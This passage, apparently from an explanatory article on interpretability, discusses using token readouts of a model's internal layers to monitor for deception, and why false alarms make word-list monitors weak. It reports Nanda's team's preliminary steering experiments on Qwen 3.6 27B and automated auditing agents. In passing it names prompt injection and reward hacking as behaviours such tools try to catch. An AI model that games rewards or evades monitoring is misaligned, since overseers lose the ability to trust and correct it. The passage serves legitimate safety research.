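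The two uses differ partly in how much false alarms matter. An investigator already knows that something odd has happened, and a wrong suggestion wastes an hour or two. A monitor checks every conversation, so its false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves deception, and a word list catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 80 deceptive ones and 4,995 innocent ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The same list could still be very helpful to someone deciding which part of a single suspicious transcript to read closely.

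An investigator who gets an explanation from a readout can confirm it only by testing a prediction about something they haven't yet looked at, such as new prompts or the result of an intervention. If the word "injection" in a readout gave them the idea of a prompt injection, its presence in that readout is no further evidence for the idea.

Nanda's team unexpectedly found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" when they read Qwen 3.6 27B with the lens. The tokens appeared at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", and "song" or "poem" appeared soon afterwards. The team guessed that the Chinese tokens mark a step in which the model works out what kind of text it is reading.

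The team also found the same tokens in crossword clues, wordplay and gibberish, and much less often in Wikipedia articles. The tokens became less common when the team added text that made the meaning clear. The team then steered the model against the tokens as it responded to puns, poems and requests for wordplay, with two prompts of each kind and 50 responses per prompt. With steering, the model recognized the pun or rhyme less often. In one case, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of the health benefits of eggs.

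The evidence still has gaps. The team chose the prompts because the tokens were prominent in them. Ablating the tokens had very little effect. The team also used the strongest steering that left the model coherent, and steering that strong could have harmed the model's grasp of jokes in some other way. Nanda calls the results preliminary and accepts that the tokens may only indicate confusion.

Automation could speed up the first step. Nanda suggests giving the top ten tokens from every layer and position to another language model, which would probably have noticed the prompt injection. Gurnee and colleagues similarly gave the lens to an AI agent that audits other models. By Nanda's account, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders, which learn their own directions instead of using the vocabulary. It matched natural-language autoencoders in some settings but did much worse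 at explaining reward hacking and unexpected changes of language. Nanda suspects that reward hacking is hard to express in one token, since "reward" alone could mean many things. An automated reader would face the same ambiguity as the people who disagreed about "absolutely", so its explanations would need the same tests.
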